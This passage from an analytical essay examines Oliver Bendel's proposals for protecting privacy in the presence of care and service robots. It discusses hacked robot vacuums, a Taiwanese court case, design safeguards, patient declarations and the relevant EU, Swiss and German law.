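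Intruders got into Ecovacs vacuums as well. ChannelNews' *Robot Vacuums Are Spying On You* summarises an investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC, in which hackers showed that they could use a Bluetooth weakness to bypass the camera's PIN and take over cameras, microphones and loudspeakers. The headline of the Techdirt article that Pam reposted is about actual attacks, in which vacuums shouted obscenities and chased dogs. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither shows that anybody secretly watched a family for long. But the owners in the headline noticed the attack because the vacuum shouted. An intruder who only wanted to watch would have kept it quiet, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to the actual number.

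In the best-documented case, reported in *「小王前脫光擁抱」被掃地機器人錄下 人妻反控老公偷拍勝訴* (沈, 2026), a husband in Taiwan found another man's belongings in his wife's holiday home in late 2023. He then saw her through the robot vacuum, naked and embracing the man. A civil court in Taoyuan awarded him 500,000 Taiwan dollars for the affair. In August 2026 newspapers reported that a criminal court had sentenced him to five months for recording sexual images of her without good cause, a judgment he could still appeal. He could convert the sentence into a fine of about 150,000 Taiwan dollars, although TechSpot's *Man uses robot vacuum to catch cheating wife, wins $16,000 affair case* (2026) describes him as "jailed" in its headline.

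*掃地機器人抓姦，罰15萬貴嗎？* (魏, 2026) reports his defence that his wife had bought the vacuum herself, that it stood in the living room, and that it gave a voice prompt and switched on a light when it started and when it recorded. The civil courts had also accepted that he needed the footage. The criminal court countered that he had pressed the record button only after seeing the stranger on the live picture. It added that the voice prompt did not prove his wife had heard it, and that even if she had, this did not mean she had agreed to let him film her naked.

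Bendel's worry that somebody might switch on a patient's camera at the wrong moment therefore also applies to healthy people at home. The recording was possible without a leak, a hacker or any interest from the manufacturer. The case also shows that ownership does little to protect a resident, since the wife owned both the vacuum and the home. Software that blurred every human body would have protected her if her husband had been unable to switch it off in the app.

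## Bendel's proposals for design, care homes and law

Bendel divides responsibility for building safeguards such as blurring, and for deciding who may switch them off, among manufacturers, care institutions, patients and lawmakers. His fullest list of remedies is in the 2018 Telepolis article, but he does not give their costs or rank them by priority. He ends the article by calling robots in health care a dilemma that is "difficult to solve".

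Bendel has also advised politicians. Bendel (2016) alone wrote the answers in *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch*, which respond to written questions for a session of the Bundestag's Digital Agenda committee. The 2021 Swiss study *Soziale Roboter, Empathie und Emotionen* has 16 authors. Bendel and Jeanne Kreis wrote its ethics chapter, but all 16 signed the recommendations, so these are only partly his.

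### What manufacturers can build in

Bendel thinks privacy by design could be particularly effective for robots in health care, and he calls privacy by default a central term. Protective defaults help people who never open the settings menu or cannot find the right page in it. However, they also leave useful functions off until somebody turns them on. A patient who lives alone might discover only after a fall that nobody had turned on the emergency camera.

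He also suggests thermal cameras instead of ordinary ones. Thermal cameras register heat, so they can detect somebody lying on the floor without producing a recognisable picture. But a robot with no other camera can hardly tell one resident from another or read the label on a medicine bottle. The gain in privacy is also smaller than it looks, because a heat image still shows whether somebody is in bed and whether they are alone, even in the dark. In *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht*, Bendel and Kreis list thermal cameras among the sensors that can be used for surveillance.

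Encryption protects recordings from thieves and eavesdroppers, but not from people who hold a key, and somebody has to manage the keys. A carer who opens Lio's camera feed is an authorised user, and the husband in Taiwan did not have to break any encryption. Bendel proposes that only an authorised person should decrypt security robots' recordings, so the protection depends on who grants the authorisation. The 2017 Telepolis article leaves open whether that would be the operator, the police or a judge. It also proposes separating raw data from application data. A guard might then learn that somebody is lying in a doorway without seeing who it is.

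Deleting data limits what a later intruder or a curious employee can find. But it also removes the information the robot needs to remember a patient, and it may destroy evidence of a fall or mistreatment.

Bendel proposed filters for delivery robots that would leave out faces and certain parts of the body. These would hardly affect the robots' work, because a delivery robot has to avoid passers-by but doesn't need to know who they are. A care robot that has to bring the right medicine to the right person is more dependent on recognition, though it could still exclude parts of the body.

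Bendel has become somewhat more critical of the cloud. In 2016 he advised the Bundestag committee to prefer national providers and private clouds, and not to take networking too far. In 2018 he questioned cloud services and networked systems in principle, and argued that therapy often doesn't need them. Avoiding the cloud removes the risk of untraceable copies, but it also rules out remote help and more demanding speech processing. A private cloud is a compromise, but it needs competent staff, and a small nursing home may well protect its own servers less effectively than a large provider would.

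Bendel concedes that an alternative to networking is "difficult" for patients in very poor condition who need protection from themselves or their surroundings. These patients are often the least able to check what data passes through the connection.

The cheapest of Bendel's proposals is a robot that tells people it is a machine and points out its own risks, aloud or on its screen, in large letters, simple language and easily understood icons. Bendel and Kreis add a "but" to the usual statement "I am only a machine". The robot could go on to say that it may be connected to a cloud, that employees may later evaluate the conversation, and that in an extreme case the police may knock on the door. This is much more useful than the usual statement alone, because people also learn who may be listening.

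Such warnings improve understanding, which is part of informational autonomy, but they don't change the data flows. They may also spoil the company that a social robot is supposed to provide. Bendel and Kreis acknowledge that reminding users that a robot is a machine can disturb the relationship, and that nobody has studied whether the effect of these reminders wears off. People's habit of clicking away cookie banners suggests that it might.

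### Robot-free rooms and quotas

Bendel regards hospitals and nursing homes as places of retreat, where staff could switch a robot off, lock it out or keep it away from certain zones. Care institutions can do this without waiting for better robots, and it is the only remedy he lists that also protects solitude.

Bendel adds that patients can use a robot-free zone only if they can physically reach it. For a patient who cannot leave their bed, the zone would have to be the bedroom, and then the robot could not bring a glass of water. Fixed hours might work better than fixed rooms. The robot could deliver things when the patient calls and otherwise stay outside.

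Bendel has proposed a robot quota for different purposes. In 2016 he raised it before the Bundestag committee as a limit on the share of robots in a company, out of concern for jobs. In 2018 he suggested it as a possible measure for care institutions, and in his chapter with Kreis it is a limit on the number of security robots in a given area. A quota is a rather crude way to protect privacy, because one Lio can gather more data than ten Paros. A care home would do better to limit cameras or the robots' access to bedrooms.

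Schulze, Bendel and colleagues, in *Empfehlungen zum Umgang mit sozialen Robotern in der Schweiz*, propose robot-free spaces or quotas, at least for a transitional period, to reassure people who are wary of robots. They add that robots must not be allowed everywhere in a nursing home or private household just because they can move around, and they ask whether other methods could partly replace voice and face recognition. They also want information brochures to explain the conflict between personal and informational autonomy, and staff to discuss it with each patient and their relatives. These discussions take time, which is scarce in institutions that buy robots to relieve their staff.

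### The patient declaration

Bendel proposes that patients decide in advance whether and how robots may treat or care for them. According to the bibliography of his *Pflegeroboter aus Sicht der Maschinenethik* (2018), he published a supplement to the patient declaration for this purpose in March 2017. A patient declaration, or advance directive, records which medical treatment a person wants if they can no longer decide. In Bendel's supplement, the person can exclude certain robots, or all of them, and state what should happen to their data. They can offer the data to research, though Bendel adds that this should not become a general duty.

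A woman might, for example, let a robot bring her meals but not enter the bathroom, and let it report a fall to her doctor but not to the manufacturer. She would make these choices in good health, without a salesperson or an overworked nurse waiting for her signature. That is an advantage over consenting on the day she enters a care home, when refusing may seem ungrateful or risky.

In the abstract of his 2018 keynote, *Service Robots from an Ethical Point of View*, Bendel acknowledges that the patient's specifications in his proposed declaration may conflict with personal interests, or with the business interests of the hospital or nursing home. He says he still believes in the declaration, but the abstract does not give his reasons.

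The two conflicts deserve different answers. Suppose a home has bought a robot so that one nurse can look after a ward at night, but three residents have refused robots. The home must then either pay for more staff or treat the refusals as wishes it cannot fulfil. The declaration would be worth very little if a business interest like this could override it. Schulze and colleagues recommend that companies keep offering services that work without robots, and a refusal can have an effect only where such services exist.

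A conflict with the patient's own interests is harder to resolve. The woman who excluded every camera may later fall in her room and lie there until morning. Adults are entitled to accept such risks if they understood them when they signed. Bendel rightly insists that patients need to know what the sensors can do, but people who fill in a declaration years in advance cannot know which sensors there will be. Somebody who agreed to "care robots" in 2017 may have been thinking of a machine that carries towels, not one that follows whole conversations.

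Patients with advanced dementia can no longer revise their choice, although their wishes may seem to change. A man who once rejected all robots might now visibly enjoy stroking Paro. Enforcing his refusal would deprive him of a harmless pleasure, but ignoring it would set aside his declaration in the very situation he wrote it for. Swiss civil law offers a partial model. Swiss doctors need not follow an ordinary patient declaration if they have reasonable doubt that it still matches the patient's presumed wishes.

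It would be sensible to treat permission and refusal differently. Staff can cautiously relax a refusal by letting the man hold Paro for ten minutes and watching his reaction. A mistaken permission to share data is harder to correct, because nobody can retrieve copies already sent elsewhere. Permissions should therefore expire when a robot gets new sensors or software, unless the patient or a representative renews them.

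A declaration also has limits on a shared ward, because it binds the staff who care for the person who signed it, but the robot's sensors pick up everyone within range. If one resident refuses cameras and the neighbour wants a robot, the robot may film both of them in the corridor.

### Sliders, secrets and emotion recognition

A patient who can still decide may prefer to adjust the robot directly. Bendel's morality menu is a set of controls that lets users transfer their own moral preferences to a machine. A team at FHNW first built one in 2019 and 2020 for a chatbot called MOBO. *A CARE-MOMO for Lio* describes a version for care robots that Marc Heimann developed in 2022 under Bendel's supervision. Patients use sliders to switch functions on and off. According to the project's summary in Bendel's *Abstracts*, the sliders fall into three categories, and the manufacturer may adopt the prototype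 in whole or in part.

The summary does not name the categories or mention data. *The CARE-MOMO in Florence*, a later post on the project, describes the sliders as supporting personal autonomy, so there is no good reason to count CARE-MOMO as a privacy control. The same design would suit one, though. Sliders for the camera, face recognition and conversation storage would end the "all or nothing" consent that older people face with many robots.

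Even then, the menu could create new data. If several residents share a Lio, it has to identify each one to apply the right settings, most obviously through face recognition. A card or a bedside tag would identify them less intrusively. The saved settings also record a person's moral and social convictions, which some people would not want to leave on a nursing home's computer.

The chatbot BESTBOT raises a more basic difficulty, because it looks for users' problems in their faces as well as in their text. Bendel and Kreis acknowledge that face recognition can help avert harm in this way but may also cause it. To detect sadness, the chatbot has to examine the faces of cheerful users too.

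A considerate robot has to observe more when it, rather than the patient, must recognise what matters. Bendel and Kreis describe a care robot whose patients fear that it will pass on their secrets. They suggest that it could keep quiet when it has recognised a secret or when the patient has said, "That is a secret." The first option requires the software to interpret everything the patient says, while the second requires it to recognise only one sentence. An off switch or a no-go area requires no observation of the patient. Machine ethics can therefore protect privacy best when people state their wishes, because a machine that has to guess them must observe more, which conflicts with privacy. But guessing is most useful for patients who can no longer speak or operate a slider.

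### What Bendel asks of lawmakers

In the 2018 article, Bendel calls on lawyers, computer scientists, roboticists, standards organisations and politicians to develop standards and laws that guarantee privacy as well as physical safety. He notes that in the United States, the rules for government access to a robot's stored data depend on how the law classifies the robot. He suggests adjustments to protect patients but does not draft any rules. Asked about liability in 2016, he told the Bundestag committee that he had to be reserved because he is not a legal scholar.

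Bendel and Kreis also warn against intervening in the development of social robots too early or irrevocably, and they would ban the development or use of particular robots only in exceptional cases. But they accuse companies of promoting ethical guidelines in the hope of avoiding laws. Schulze and colleagues would leave research as free as possible and regulate the sale and use of robots, which largely reconciles these two positions. Bendel and Kreis state that the approaches in their chapter, including bans on emotion recognition in care robots, are not recommendations.

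In *Rechtliche Aspekte sozialer Roboter*, Simmler and Zingg found in 2021 that no comprehensive robot law existed anywhere, but ordinary law applies to robots. They distinguish the manufacturer, the distributor, the user and the "implementer", such as a nursing home, which has the real control because it decides how to use the robot. They also discuss Bendel's five dimensions of social robots and argue that closeness to people can require greater care. A robot that lives with someone would then have to meet a higher standard than one that greets customers in a bank.

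### How the proposals compare with current law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports Bendel's list more strongly than he suggests. He mentions it for the right to be forgotten and for better access to information, but since May 2018 it has also required data protection by design and by default. *Empfehlungen zum Datenschutz* (2023), from HSPV NRW, a German university for police and public administration, names the GDPR and Germany's federal data protection act as the main rules for social robots.

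The GDPR places its design duty on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. In a nursing home, this will often be the home itself, which can refuse to buy a badly designed robot but can hardly rebuild one. The GDPR only encourages manufacturers to take data protection into account, unless they process the data themselves. It also exempts purely personal or household activities, so it offers little help against a relative who watches the living room through a robot vacuum cleaner.

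The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU regulation, comes closer to what Bendel asks of manufacturers. It will require them to ship connected products with secure default settings, protect stored and transmitted data, limit data processing to what is necessary and let users delete their data easily. These duties are due to begin on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited security holes since September 2026. The act doesn't cover robots that count as medical devices, which have separate rules, so some care robots may never have to meet its requirements.

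Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A nursing home is a workplace, so a robot there generally may not infer carers' emotions. It may infer residents' emotions, but the act classes this use as high-risk and requires operators to inform the people concerned. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems.

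The act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices. BESTBOT's analysis of faces would fit that definition, but its analysis of typed text would not. The act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not require the further disclosure about clouds and employees that Bendel and Kreis would add.

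Switzerland, where Lio comes from, is not in the EU. Its revised data protection act took effect in September 2023 and likewise requires data protection by design and by default. Nursing homes run by a canton or a municipality are usually subject to cantonal law instead. Swiss manufacturers that sell in the EU also have to follow the EU's product rules.

Germany has the most concrete rule for homes. It bans everyday smart products that can record sound or images unnoticed and transmit them over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth (Bundesnetzagentur, 2024). The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency, explicitly includes robot vacuums, and the deciding factor for them is whether a light or sound shows that they are recording. This signal resembles Bendel's virtual knock, but it comes during the recording rather than before it.

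The rule works well against secret cameras, but a signal does not show that the people being recorded have consented. If the husband in Taiwan described his vacuum correctly, it had both a light and a voice prompt, and might have passed the German test. The agency does not discuss care robots, but a camera feed that a nurse can open without any signal in the patient's room raises the same problem, and a small lamp would be a cheap remedy.

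None of these laws gives residents a robot-free room, a human carer in place of a robot or a binding robot declaration, the three proposals on Bendel's list that go furthest beyond existing law.

### Informational self-defence

Bendel's 2017 article offers "informational self-defense" to people whom neither settings nor laws protect. He describes it as an act, arising from digital disobedience or in the heat of the moment, meant to protect a person's informational autonomy and digital identity. He writes that society needs to discuss when to strike back against robots, but he gives no criteria.

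The idea is most plausible for passers-by, who cannot change a delivery robot's settings. Turning away or holding a hand in front of the lens harms nobody, but kicking the robot over damages someone else's property and may injure another pedestrian. The person who kicks it also usually cannot know whether it was recording. A reasonable limit would be to allow only steps that briefly block the sensors and leave the robot intact.

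Schulze and colleagues use the milder term "digital self-defence". They want to enable people to resist surveillance by robots through better cybersecurity, data protection, education and training. In either version, a bedridden patient would need someone else to cover the camera, and in a nursing home that person will usually work for the institution that bought the robot.
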